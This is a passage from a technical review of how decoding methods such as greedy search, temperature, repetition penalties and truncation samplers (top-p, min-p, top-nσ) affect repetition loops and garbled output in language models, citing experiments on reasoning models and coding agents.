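In Arora and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, greedy decoding and beam search, the two rules that search for probable text, produced the most repetition. This is partly because the most probable text can be unlike typical text, even under a perfect model. Errors in what the model has learned make the problem worse, because a rule that always takes the top choice can make the same error every time.

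### Why the most probable text is not typical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of every flip. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 10^28 such sequences and only one with all heads. So 100 flips will give between 50 and 70 heads about 97% of the time, and almost never 100.

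Greedy decoding picks the most likely word at each step. People regularly use words that a reader would not have guessed, so a text containing only the most likely words is unusual, even if each word is reasonable in context.

In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne tested the quality of a translation model's most probable output. Beam search usually misses this output, so they built an exact search that always finds it. For more than half of the sentences in an English–German test set, the most probable translation was empty. This can happen because each added token lowers a translation's probability. If each token of a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. If the model gives the end token a probability of only one in ten thousand at the start, the empty translation is still about a hundred times as probable. This is partly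 a flaw in the model, since human translations are hardly ever empty, but beam search had hidden it by missing the empty output.

Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in open-ended writing, where beam search and low temperatures led to generic, repetitive text. Searching for probable text naturally leads to repetition, because a passage that has already occurred several times is easy to predict. If every token in a loop has a probability of 0.99, the next 100 tokens have a joint probability of 0.37. For 100 tokens of prose with a probability of 0.3 each, the joint probability is about 5 × 10^−53.

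### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping in nine open-weight reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They drew 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. An answer counted as a loop if it contained the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 units of text) at least 20 times.

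| Model | Looping answers under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

All nine models looped less as the temperature rose. If ten occurrences of a 10-gram are enough to count as a loop, the rates rise to 84% for OpenThinker3-1.5B and 49% for QwQ-32B. The researchers read the additional cases and found nearly all of them harmless, such as a formula that recurs in a long calculation.

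The two OpenThinker3 models learned from answers written by QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. Their results by problem difficulty also support this conclusion. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest third.

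The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often reached the answer and then kept generating statements that they would now write it down, so solving more problems gave them more chances to loop.

Repeated greedy answers to one problem are often nearly identical, so these comparisons are based on 60 problems rather than 1,200 independent answers. The gap between 30% and 4% is still too large to be noise. The comparison of hard and easy problems is less precise because it uses only 20 of each, but most of the other models show the same pattern.

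The researchers also examined the point where a loop began. In one problem, 12 letters form six two-letter words at random, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, got stuck restating that each word is a sorted pair. They cut its text off where the final loop started and let both the student and the teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. They then drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 to check them for a step that would help solve the problem. GPT-5 found such a step in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

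In another trace, however, the student had already repeated itself several times before its final loop, and all five of the teacher's continuations got stuck in the same loop. A prefix like this may therefore cause even a better model to loop, much as wrong answers in the history led to more wrong answers in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

### A hard step beside an easy one

A loop can start where one step is hard to learn and another is easy. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and returns to an earlier point with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn because it works the same way in every problem. The correct step varies between problems, and the student cannot distinguish it from four others, so it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. With greedy decoding, the teacher would always move forward,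 but the student goes back because 0.3 is now the highest probability. If the student's choice depends only on its current point in the solution, it goes back every time it reaches this one.

Pipis and colleagues prove a general version. There are $n$ equally common situations, each with its own correct step, which the training texts take with a probability of $1-p$. In every situation, the texts take the same easy step with a probability of $p$. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it uses the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the others. Its average loss is

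$$-p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

This is lowest when each probability equals the frequency of that step across all situations, so $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. The easy step becomes the top choice when $n$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, so for $p = 0.3$, three indistinguishable steps are enough. These probabilities are the best possible for a student that cannot tell the situations apart, so more training texts of the same kind will not help unless the student learns to distinguish them.

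To test this, the researchers trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on a version of the star-graph task with a start node added in front of the center. The training texts were walks that moved towards the target with a probability of 0.7 and jumped back to the start with a probability of 0.3. With five long paths, greedy decoding often bounced between the start and the center. Unlike the student in the example, a transformer has access to its history, and some of its walks escaped the loop. The model still reached the target in only 5% of cases, below the 20% expected from picking a path at random. With shorter paths, the correct step was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

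### What temperature changes

In the example with five indistinguishable steps, temperature changes the probabilities as follows:

| Temperature | Student goes back | Student takes the correct step | Teacher takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

A higher temperature gets the student out of the loop but does not help it identify the correct step. At any temperature, the correct step has a probability of at most one in six, because the student has six options and gives five of them the same score.

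The trained transformer behaved similarly. In a variant where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, its accuracy rose from almost zero under greedy decoding to 72% at temperature 1. A perfect learner would have been right nearly every time, and the transformer's walks were 2.7 times as long as such a learner's. On AIME problems, the OpenThinker3 models likewise rarely loop at high temperatures but still write much longer answers than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

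### Small errors that persist

Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In another version of the task, the teacher picks one of the five paths at random, walks to its end and, if the target isn't there, returns to the start and picks again. The trained transformer gave each path close to the correct probability of 0.2, but its small errors were correlated over time. The path with the highest probability stayed the same from one visit to the start to the next in 80% of cases. Under greedy decoding, the model therefore kept returning to the same one or two paths. It took its most-visited path 12 times on average and found the target only 44% of the time.

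Copying earlier choices can be at most part of the explanation, because the transformer's second most likely word also stayed the same in 60% of cases, even though greedy decoding always chooses the most likely one.

Sampling almost completely solves this version. Accuracy rose to about 99% at the positive temperatures tested, and at temperature 1 the walks were no longer than the teacher's. How well temperature works thus depends on the size of the learning errors. Greedy decoding is also partly responsible for the loops. Even a perfect learner, which would give all five paths exactly the same probability, would loop under greedy decoding if ties were always broken in the same order.

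### Why a loop is hard to leave

Once a model starts to repeat itself, it gives further repetition a higher probability. In the two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Pipis and colleagues produced this effect in the star-graph task by making one training text in a thousand an endless loop. The model still behaved normally at first, but after several repetitions it became almost certain to repeat again. This is a reasonable prediction, since a text that has already repeated itself many times is probably one of the rare looping ones.

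Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculated when escape becomes impossible. If $Q_j$ is the probability of completing repetition $j$ once the loop has reached it, a loop that has run $k$ times survives another $m$ repetitions with a probability of

$$Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \dots \times Q_{k+m-1}$$

Plain sampling leaves some chance of leaving the loop at every token. Top-p sampling with $p$ = 0.9 removes that chance when the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, because the candidate set then contains only that token. If every token of the loop reaches this level and stays there, the loop never ends. If a temperature of 0.7 is applied before top-p, an original probability of 0.823 is enough.

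Chen and Wang gave 11 open-weight models texts that repeated a sentence or a line up to 200 times. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the loops were still inescapable over the last ten repetitions. No loop was inescapable under plain sampling, but a tiny chance of escape helps little when the output length is limited. For example, a loop that continues with a probability of 0.999 at each repetition has a 74% chance of lasting another 300 repetitions.

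Chen and Wang confirmed this in free generation by asking two models 360 times each for structured text such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 answers from Qwen3-4B and 54 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until they reached the limit. Without truncation, at temperature 0.6, the numbers were 53 and 40. At temperature 1, they fell to 24 and 0.

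### Repetition penalties and their costs

Instead of raising the temperature, users can lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Inference software offers several ways to do this:

- A repetition penalty divides the score of every token that has already occurred by a number such as 1.2, or multiplies it by that number if the score is negative.
- A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has occurred, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each occurrence.
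- N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a sequence of $n$ tokens already in the text.

Because the repetition penalty divides scores, its effect depends on how large they are. Adding 10 to every score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but changes the size of the penalty. Dividing by 1.2 lowers a score of 2 by 0.33 and a score of 12 by 2. The same setting can therefore be mild in one model and severe in another.

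All of these methods can also suppress repetition that the text needs. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E4B, one of Google's open-weight models, for a program in Rust. With a repetition penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 answers ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code. In one of them, the model replaced the command "writeln!", which it had already used, with "writable!", which doesn't exist. At 1.15 the code was unaffected. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a penalty of 1.2 removed all loops but made 73% of the outputs incoherent by the study's threshold.

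The DRY penalty ("Don't Repeat Yourself") tries to act only when a passage is about to repeat. For each candidate token, it finds the longest stretch at the end of the current text that also occurred earlier with that token after it. If this match has a length of $m \geq 2$ tokens, DRY subtracts

$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,m-2}$$

from the token's score at the usual settings. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry leaves at noon. The ferry leaves at", with each word as one token. The last four words match the opening, so "noon" loses 2.45 points, and its probability falls from 50% to about 8%. After a match of seven tokens the penalty is 13.1, which divides the odds by about half a million.

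Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, compared these methods on several models. Weidmann invented DRY. Their loop measure is the share of steps at which the new token continues a match of at least four tokens with earlier text, which also includes harmless repeats. On three models with up to 7 billion parameters, DRY reduced it by 47%, from 12.4% to 6.5%. A control that lowered the scores of random tokens equally often had practically no effect, so the matching itself must be responsible. The team also measured what each method cost Llama-3-70B on two standard tests:

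| Method | Steps that continue a repeat | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 92.1% | 79.2% |
| Repetition penalty | 6.5% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| N-gram blocking | 3.5% | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| DRY | 4.2% | 92.0% | 79.1% |

DRY does not appear to lower accuracy here, but Chen and Wang found that it lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. They attribute the loss to the constant reuse of expressions in derivations. Their explanation is well supported, because accuracy recovered when they replaced the part of the penalty that depends on match length. Weidmann and colleagues may have seen no loss because the two studies used different models and because MATH-500 solutions probably repeat more expressions than GSM8K solutions do. Weidmann and colleagues also ran their loop tests at temperature 1 with texts of at most 256 tokens, so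 the tests cover little of the low-temperature looping found in reasoning models.

DRY also penalizes loops of short lines or database records only slightly. To protect formatting, it stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so these loops never build up a long match. In Chen and Wang's tests, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between such marks. They propose a penalty that instead grows with the number of times a continuation has already occurred. Used alone, it left only one of 1,800 structured answers looping at the length limit and did not lower accuracy in mathematics, though the model listed fewer new items than with DRY.

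No penalty can distinguish repetition the user wants from repetition they don't. When Chen and Wang asked for a text to be repeated word for word, the DRY penalty reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

### Loops in production and in models from 2026

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that explains the code of financial software. In 75% to 80% of the test runs, loops raised the processing time from 28 minutes to between 40 and 160 minutes. The model repeated business rules, method names, or the closing lines of diagrams until it reached the token limit.

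A presence penalty of 1.2 stopped only the repeated business rules. This may be because, according to Chen and Wang's calculations, a fixed penalty cannot break a loop once the model scores the repeated text far enough above the alternatives. Beam search with a width of 5 stopped all three kinds of repetition, as did further training. The beam search result is surprising because beam search made GPT-2 more repetitive, and it depended on when the search ended. No answers looped when the search stopped as soon as it had five finished texts, but 60% did when it continued to look for more probable ones. Stopping early probably helps because it favors texts that end. The report covers a single system with fairly fixed outputs, so the remedy may not work for stories or conversation.

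Models released in 2026 still loop, even when their output is sampled. Lazaridis and colleagues tested four Gemma 4 models at temperature 0.7 with prompts that ask for long lists. The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to name the 88 constellations. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and every later entry was "Volans". The largest model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of the television series *The Wire* when it reasoned first, and in none when it answered directly. On a separate set of prompts and random seeds, the four models looped in 46 of 384 answers, or 12%. Most of these prompts were rewordings of ones already known to cause loops, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

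*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports similar behavior in Qwen3.5-4B, whose reasoning was especially long and repetitive on the tasks where it performed worst. Many of these long texts were loops. All of these measurements come from open-weight models. Google warns that Gemini 3 may loop at low temperatures, which suggests that closed models have the problem too, but the warning gives no frequency.

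## Tests with more randomness: garbled text and unfinished answers

A higher temperature gets a model out of loops, but it also makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. Above a certain temperature, which differs between models, sentences become strings of unrelated words and answers run on until they reach the length limit.

### How temperature brings in the tail

Suppose at some step the right token has a probability of 0.9, and 10,000 wrong tokens share the other 0.1 equally. The right token is then 90,000 times as probable as any single wrong one. A temperature of $T$ raises this ratio to the power $1/T$, so at temperature 2 it falls to 300. The 10,000 wrong tokens together are then about 33 times as probable as the right one.

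| Temperature | Chance of the right token | Tokens kept by top-p 0.9 | Tokens kept by min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 39% | about 8,400 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9% | about 9,000 | 1 |

The first two columns describe plain sampling. Top-p fails at high temperatures because it keeps adding tokens until they hold 90% of the probability, and at those temperatures most of the probability is on the wrong tokens. Min-p compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token, so it would admit the wrong tokens only at a temperature of about 5. Top-k with $k$ = 50 always keeps 49 wrong tokens. Their combined probability is 0.05% at temperature 1, but 14% at temperature 2.

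Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cuts the total chance of a wrong token more than a hundredfold, so a low temperature already prevents most of the wrong tokens that a truncation sampler would prevent.

Real models behave much like this example. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined one step in a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B, just after the words "three hundred years ago". Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 enlarged the candidate set from 4 tokens to 51,845 with top-p 0.9, and from 4 to 8 with min-p 0.1.

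### Top-nσ and other newer samplers

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, proposed a sampler whose candidate set does not depend on the temperature. It works directly on the scores $z_v$ and keeps every token that satisfies

$$z_v \ge \max_u z_u - n\,\sigma(z)$$

where $\sigma(z)$ is the standard deviation of the scores over the whole vocabulary. The usual setting is $n$ = 1. A temperature of $T$ divides every score by $T$, which also divides the highest score and the standard deviation by $T$. The condition becomes

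$$\frac{z_v}{T} \ge \frac{\max_u z_u}{T} - \frac{n\,\sigma(z)}{T}$$

and multiplying by $T$ gives the original condition again. Temperature can therefore shift probability between the tokens in the set, but it cannot add or remove any.

In the ferry example, with "noon" at 0.50, "six" at 0.30, "dawn" at 0.15 and "least" at 0.05, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.86. The score of "six" is 0.51 below that of "noon", so "six" stays in. The score of "dawn" is 1.20 below, so "dawn" drops out. At temperature 2, these two gaps and the standard deviation are all half as large, so the same two words stay in, but the chance of "noon" falls from 63% to 56%.

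Tang and colleagues based the rule on the scores of Llama-3-8B. The scores of most tokens followed a bell curve, and these tokens carried almost no probability, while a few tokens with much higher scores carried nearly all of it. The rule measures each token's distance below the top score rather than above the average, because when the top score was furthest above the average, the model was most confident and few other tokens were worth keeping.

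Min-p also sets its cutoff relative to the highest score. With a fraction of 0.1, it keeps tokens whose score is within ln 10 ≈ 2.3 of the highest, whatever the other scores are. Tang and colleagues therefore describe it as a static cutoff, despite its reputation for adapting to the model's confidence. If the temperature is applied first, this distance grows in proportion to it, so min-p 0.1 at temperature 2 keeps the same tokens as min-p 0.01 at temperature 1. With a standard deviation of 1.9, which Tang and colleagues give as typical, top-nσ keeps tokens with at least 15% of the top token's probability at temperature 1. The two rules are similar at that temperature and differ more as it rises.

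Two other recent samplers also set their cutoff from the whole distribution. P-less keeps every token whose probability is at least $\sum_u p(u)^2$, the chance that two independent draws give the same token. Top-H adds tokens from most to least probable until the entropy of the set reaches a given share, such as 40%, of the entropy of the full distribution.

La Rosa describes P-less as unaffected by temperature, but the formula contradicts this. In the ferry example, its threshold is 0.365 at temperature 1, which only "noon" exceeds. At temperature 2 the threshold falls to 0.287 and "six", now at 0.294, gets in as well. Measurements by Roush and colleagues confirm that the set grows. They had ten models write long stories and recorded how many tokens each rule kept at the median step:

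| Sampler | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 54 |
| P-less | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Thirteen models at moderate temperatures

La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters under plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The first two are typical of ordinary use and the third is slightly above it. On MMLU-Pro, the models scored as follows, in percent:

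| Model | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Loss from 0.7 to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 38 | 10 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40 | 33 | 3 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61 | 59 | 33 | 29 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 47 | 36 | 27 | 19 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39 | 41 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44 | 43 | 27 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 29 | 35 | 20 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65 | 66 | 58 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63 | 55 | 59 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63 | 65 | 60 | 3 |
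| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 60 | 58 | 3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48 | 47 | 47 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 61 | 65 | −1 |

La Rosa calls the top six fragile and the other seven robust, but the boundary is less clear than those names imply. Mistral-7B's accuracy was so low to begin with that its nine-point loss was a third of its score, almost as large a share as Llama-3-8B lost. Newer models are not reliably more robust. Of the two 2026 models tested, Qwen3.5-9B lost 29 points and Gemma-4-E4B lost 5.

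Most of the lost accuracy came from answers that reached the token limit or contained nothing the grader could read. The share of these answers rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in the six fragile models, while the share of finished but wrong answers did not rise. In one answer, Llama-3.1-8B began with a sensible plan for calculating the value of an inventory but ended in a string of unrelated words such as "sieve Con Palette sediment conduit France".

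Answers can also hit the length limit at temperature 0.7 without being garbled. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 classify 152 answers with the source model and temperature hidden. All eight of Llama-3.1-8B's unfinished answers at 0.7 were coherent reasoning that ran out of space, while all eight at 1.3 were garbled. The sample is small and covers only one fragile model.

The answers that finished at temperature 1.3 were often as good as usual. Only 19 of Llama-3.1-8B's 150 answers ended in the requested form, but 79% of those were correct, the same as with greedy decoding on the same questions. Finished answers from Hermes-3 and Mistral-7B, however, scored 16 and 21 points below greedy decoding, so randomness also damaged these models' reasoning.

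Longer answers were less likely to finish within the limit. At temperature 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B finished 49% of its answers to GSM8K, where answers are typically about 210 tokens long, but only 14% of its answers to MMLU-Pro, where they are typically about 400. If every token had the same small chance of preventing the answer from ever finishing, a rate of 49% on GSM8K would imply 26% on MMLU-Pro. Length therefore explains much of the gap but probably not all of it. MMLU-Pro's harder questions may also leave the model less certain at each step.

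This looks like the accumulation of errors that He and colleagues did not find in their prefix experiments. Their model recovered after a damaged passage, but they added no further damage while it recovered. At a high temperature, the sampler keeps adding unlikely tokens during any recovery.

Post-training can change how fragile a model is. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their post-training, but Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and 12 on GSM8K, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 and 30. With only one pair of models, we can't tell which part of post-training made the difference.

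Each task had only 50 items, so a model's loss is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were also all about business, because La Rosa took the first 50 from a test sorted by subject. He repeated the test on three models with 50 questions from all 14 subjects, and Llama-3.1-8B again lost far more than the others, dropping 43 points, compared with 6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 for Gemma-3-12B. The models answered without extended reasoning. In a check on only 25 questions, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points when it reasoned first, compared with 3 in the main test.

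### What truncation recovers

La Rosa then compared truncation samplers with plain sampling. On the six robust models in this comparison, no sampler gave a reliable gain at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. At 1.3, every sampler improved the accuracy of all four fragile models tested. Llama-3.1-8B gives the clearest picture. Its MMLU-Pro scores, averaged over four levels of numerical precision, were:

| Sampler | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
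|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% |
| Top-p 0.95, after temperature | 51.3% | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| Top-p 0.95, before temperature | 50.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Top-k 40 | 51.2% | 43.3% | 26.8% |
| Min-p 0.05, after temperature | 51.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% |
| Min-p 0.05, before temperature | 51.2% | 50.2% | 43.5% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 51.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |

Greedy decoding scored 54.0%, so high temperatures with truncation were no more accurate than decoding without randomness. Truncation recovered the accuracy lost by raising the temperature, which is why at temperature 1.0 it helped only the model that had already lost accuracy.

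The robust models also lose much of their accuracy at high enough temperatures. At 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B each lost about 40 points on MMLU-Pro, and by 2.0 neither answered more than 8% of GSM8K questions correctly. The groups differ in the temperature at which the decline begins. With top-nσ sampling, all three models in this wider test kept more than half of their original accuracy up to 2.0, the highest temperature tested.

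### Coding agents at temperature 2

Roush and colleagues extended the comparison to longer tasks and much higher temperatures, using 29 open-weight models with 1 to 122 billion parameters. Their most striking results come from coding agents built on three Qwen3.5 models. Each agent received a real issue from a GitHub project, read the code, ran commands and edited files. The issue counted as solved only if the agent's changes passed the project's tests.

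At temperature 1, the choice of sampler made little difference. At temperature 2, agents that used top-p solved none of 100 issues, while agents that used top-nσ solved 46%, 62% or 53%, depending on the model. Roush and colleagues had drawn these issues at random after finding the same pattern on an earlier set. Across both sets, the top-nσ agent alone solved the issue in 277 cases, and the top-p agent alone solved it in none.

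The top-p agents failed before the quality of their reasoning could matter, because one stray character can make a command unreadable to the software that runs it. At temperature 1.5, agents produced 15 unreadable commands per task with top-k, 6.6 with top-p and 0.08 with top-nσ. At temperature 2, agents with top-p, top-k, Top-H or plain sampling failed after three to nine steps.

On the earlier set, the smallest of the three models solved more issues with top-nσ at temperature 2 (51%) than at temperature 1 (36%). The difference may have been luck, because the model solved 46% at both temperatures on the later set.

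Three members of the team, Roush, Nguyen and Shwartz-Ziv, helped invent min-p, so they had an interest in showing that truncation matters. However, a competing sampler did better than min-p in the tests. At temperature 2, agents with min-p 0.1 solved 18%, 47% and 35% of the later issues.

Gemma-4-31B was an exception. At temperature 1.5, its agents solved about half of the issues under every rule, because top-p still kept only one token at the median step of its long texts. For three other models, it kept between 28,000 and 143,000. Roush and colleagues suspect the difference arises because Gemma limits the size of its final scores, but they did not test this. The size of a candidate set therefore depends on the model as well as the sampler's setting.

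Stories and essays broke down in the same way. On prompts that ask for at least 2,000 words, between 90% and 93% of the texts written with a truncation sampler at temperature 1 stayed coherent and free of loops. At temperature 2, the share was still 93% with top-nσ, but it fell to 69% with min-p and 1% with top-p. Changing $p$ would not have helped top-p. In a wider test with eight models, every value of $p$ gave texts that a judge model rated below 1.5 out of 10 by temperature 1.6.

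### Truncating before applying the temperature

A high temperature lets more tokens into the candidate set and evens out the probabilities within it. To separate these effects, Roush and colleagues reversed the usual order by choosing the candidate set from the original probabilities, as at temperature 1, and only then applying the temperature to the tokens in it. If evened-out probabilities were the problem, the text should still have deteriorated.

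Four models wrote stories of 8,000 tokens. When the set of allowed tokens was fixed before the temperature was applied, three of the samplers (Top-H, min-p and P-less) scored between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 10 at temperature 3, about the same as at temperature 1. When the temperature was applied first, as is usual, they scored 1.1 or 1.2. The damage with these samplers therefore came from the extra tokens that the higher temperature let into the set.

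Top-p improved only partly, from 1.0 to 2.6, and top-k did not improve. The order cannot change which tokens top-k keeps, and its 50 candidates include bad ones at most steps. At temperature 1, top-p keeps a median of two tokens per step but an average of 73, because it keeps many unlikely tokens whenever the model is uncertain. A high temperature then makes those tokens far more likely.

The order depends on the software. Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used programs for running models, apply the temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first. La Rosa found that the order matters little at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, but at 1.3 it made a 22-point difference for Llama-3.1-8B with top-p. A user who moves a high-temperature setup from one program to another can therefore get garbled text without changing any setting.

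The samplers that still work well at high temperatures also remove much of the randomness a user might want. At temperature 1, top-nσ left only one candidate at 52% of the steps, min-p 0.1 at 59% and P-less at 93%. Raising the temperature has no effect on those steps if it doesn't change the set of candidates. The tests measured quality and correctness, but not how much variety a temperature of 2 adds with these samplers.

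Such small sets also bring back loops. When Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens, 71% of the texts with top-nσ still ended in a loop at temperature 2. In a version of the test with eight models, always keeping at least the two most probable tokens lowered the share of loops from 75% to 2% and left the judged quality unchanged. The same change harmed coding agents, because an unexpected word that would be harmless in a story often breaks a command. At temperature 2, unreadable commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per task, because the agent now had a second choice even where only one token was correct.

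### When the text to read is longer

Roush and colleagues also tested whether high temperatures do more harm when the prompt is long. They hid 16 key-value pairs in text from novels, 8,000 to one million tokens long, and asked four models for the value of a given key. At temperature 1, all samplers did about equally well at every length. At 1.5, min-p, P-less and top-nσ were unaffected, while the others did worse, especially on longer texts. At one million tokens, the models retrieved 73% to 78% of the values with those three samplers, 59% with top-p and 48% with plain sampling.

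They attribute this to the model becoming less certain as the text gets longer. The entropy of the first token of the answer rose from 0.02 nats at 8,000 tokens to 0.37 at one million. More of the probability then lies outside the top token, so sampling at a high temperature picks wrong digits more often.

A second experiment, in which the models continued novels from points between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens into the text, found no such effect. At temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6, the samplers that exclude the tail scored 1.2 to 1.6 points higher than the others at every depth, and the gap showed no trend. The two findings are compatible if length matters only when it increases the models' uncertainty. In this experiment, more preceding text raised the models' entropy in some cases and lowered it in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.7 nats.

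### The dispute over min-p

When Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p, they claimed that it improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their main evidence on accuracy comes from Mistral 7B, tested on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each:

| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
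|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 6.5% | 26.3% | 0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 24.6% | 0% | 0% |

The GPQA results are weaker than they look because guessing would score 25%. A score of 24.6% at temperature 3 suggests that the model still named an option, but not that it could reason. GSM8K is more informative, because raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 left the model with about half of its accuracy under min-p and almost none under top-p.

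Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch challenged these claims in a 2025 paper subtitled "A Critical Analysis of Min-p Sampling in Language Models". According to La Rosa, they tried the same number of settings for every sampler and could no longer distinguish the gains of min-p from those of the other samplers. Trying more settings inflates the best score, and Nguyen and colleagues tried two settings for min-p and one for top-p. Their standard errors were 1 to 1.5 points, so picking the better of two equally good settings would add less than a point. That could explain some of the differences at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, but not the gap between 18.4% and 0.7%.

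The two sides partly answer different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at the same temperature, arguing that users usually pick a temperature and keep it. If each sampler were instead run at its best temperature, which is low for GSM8K, all of them would do well, with little difference between them. On this test, a user who cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose min-p at 1.5 over either sampler at 0.7. Min-p is useful to someone who wants a high temperature for another reason, such as more varied stories.

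Later results support each side at different temperatures. La Rosa, who was not involved in inventing min-p, found that it recovered much of the lost accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 but gave no reliable gain at lower temperatures on models that didn't need it. Accuracy tests cannot settle Nguyen and colleagues' claim about creative writing, which they base on human ratings that favored min-p.

### What this means at ordinary temperatures

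Developers and inference software usually set the default temperature between 0.6 and 1.0. According to La Rosa, Renze and Guven found in 2024 that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 did not affect accuracy on multiple-choice problems. He also cites a study of another new sampler, Min-k, in which top-k, top-p and min-p scored within a point of one another on GSM8K at temperature 1.

La Rosa concludes that all the models he tested except Llama-3.1-8B, 12 of 13, kept their accuracy up to temperature 1.0. This is a little too confident, because Hermes-3 also fell in the first run, from 46.7% to 36.0%, although it scored 42.7% at both temperatures in a second run. With 50 items, the same model can appear to lose ten points in one run and none in another. Nguyen and colleagues found a clearer drop in Mistral 7B, whose GSM8K score under plain sampling fell from 29.6% at temperature 0.7 to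 17.5% at 1.0. Mistral-7B lost only three points in La Rosa's tests, but the two studies used different prompts and may have used different versions of the model.

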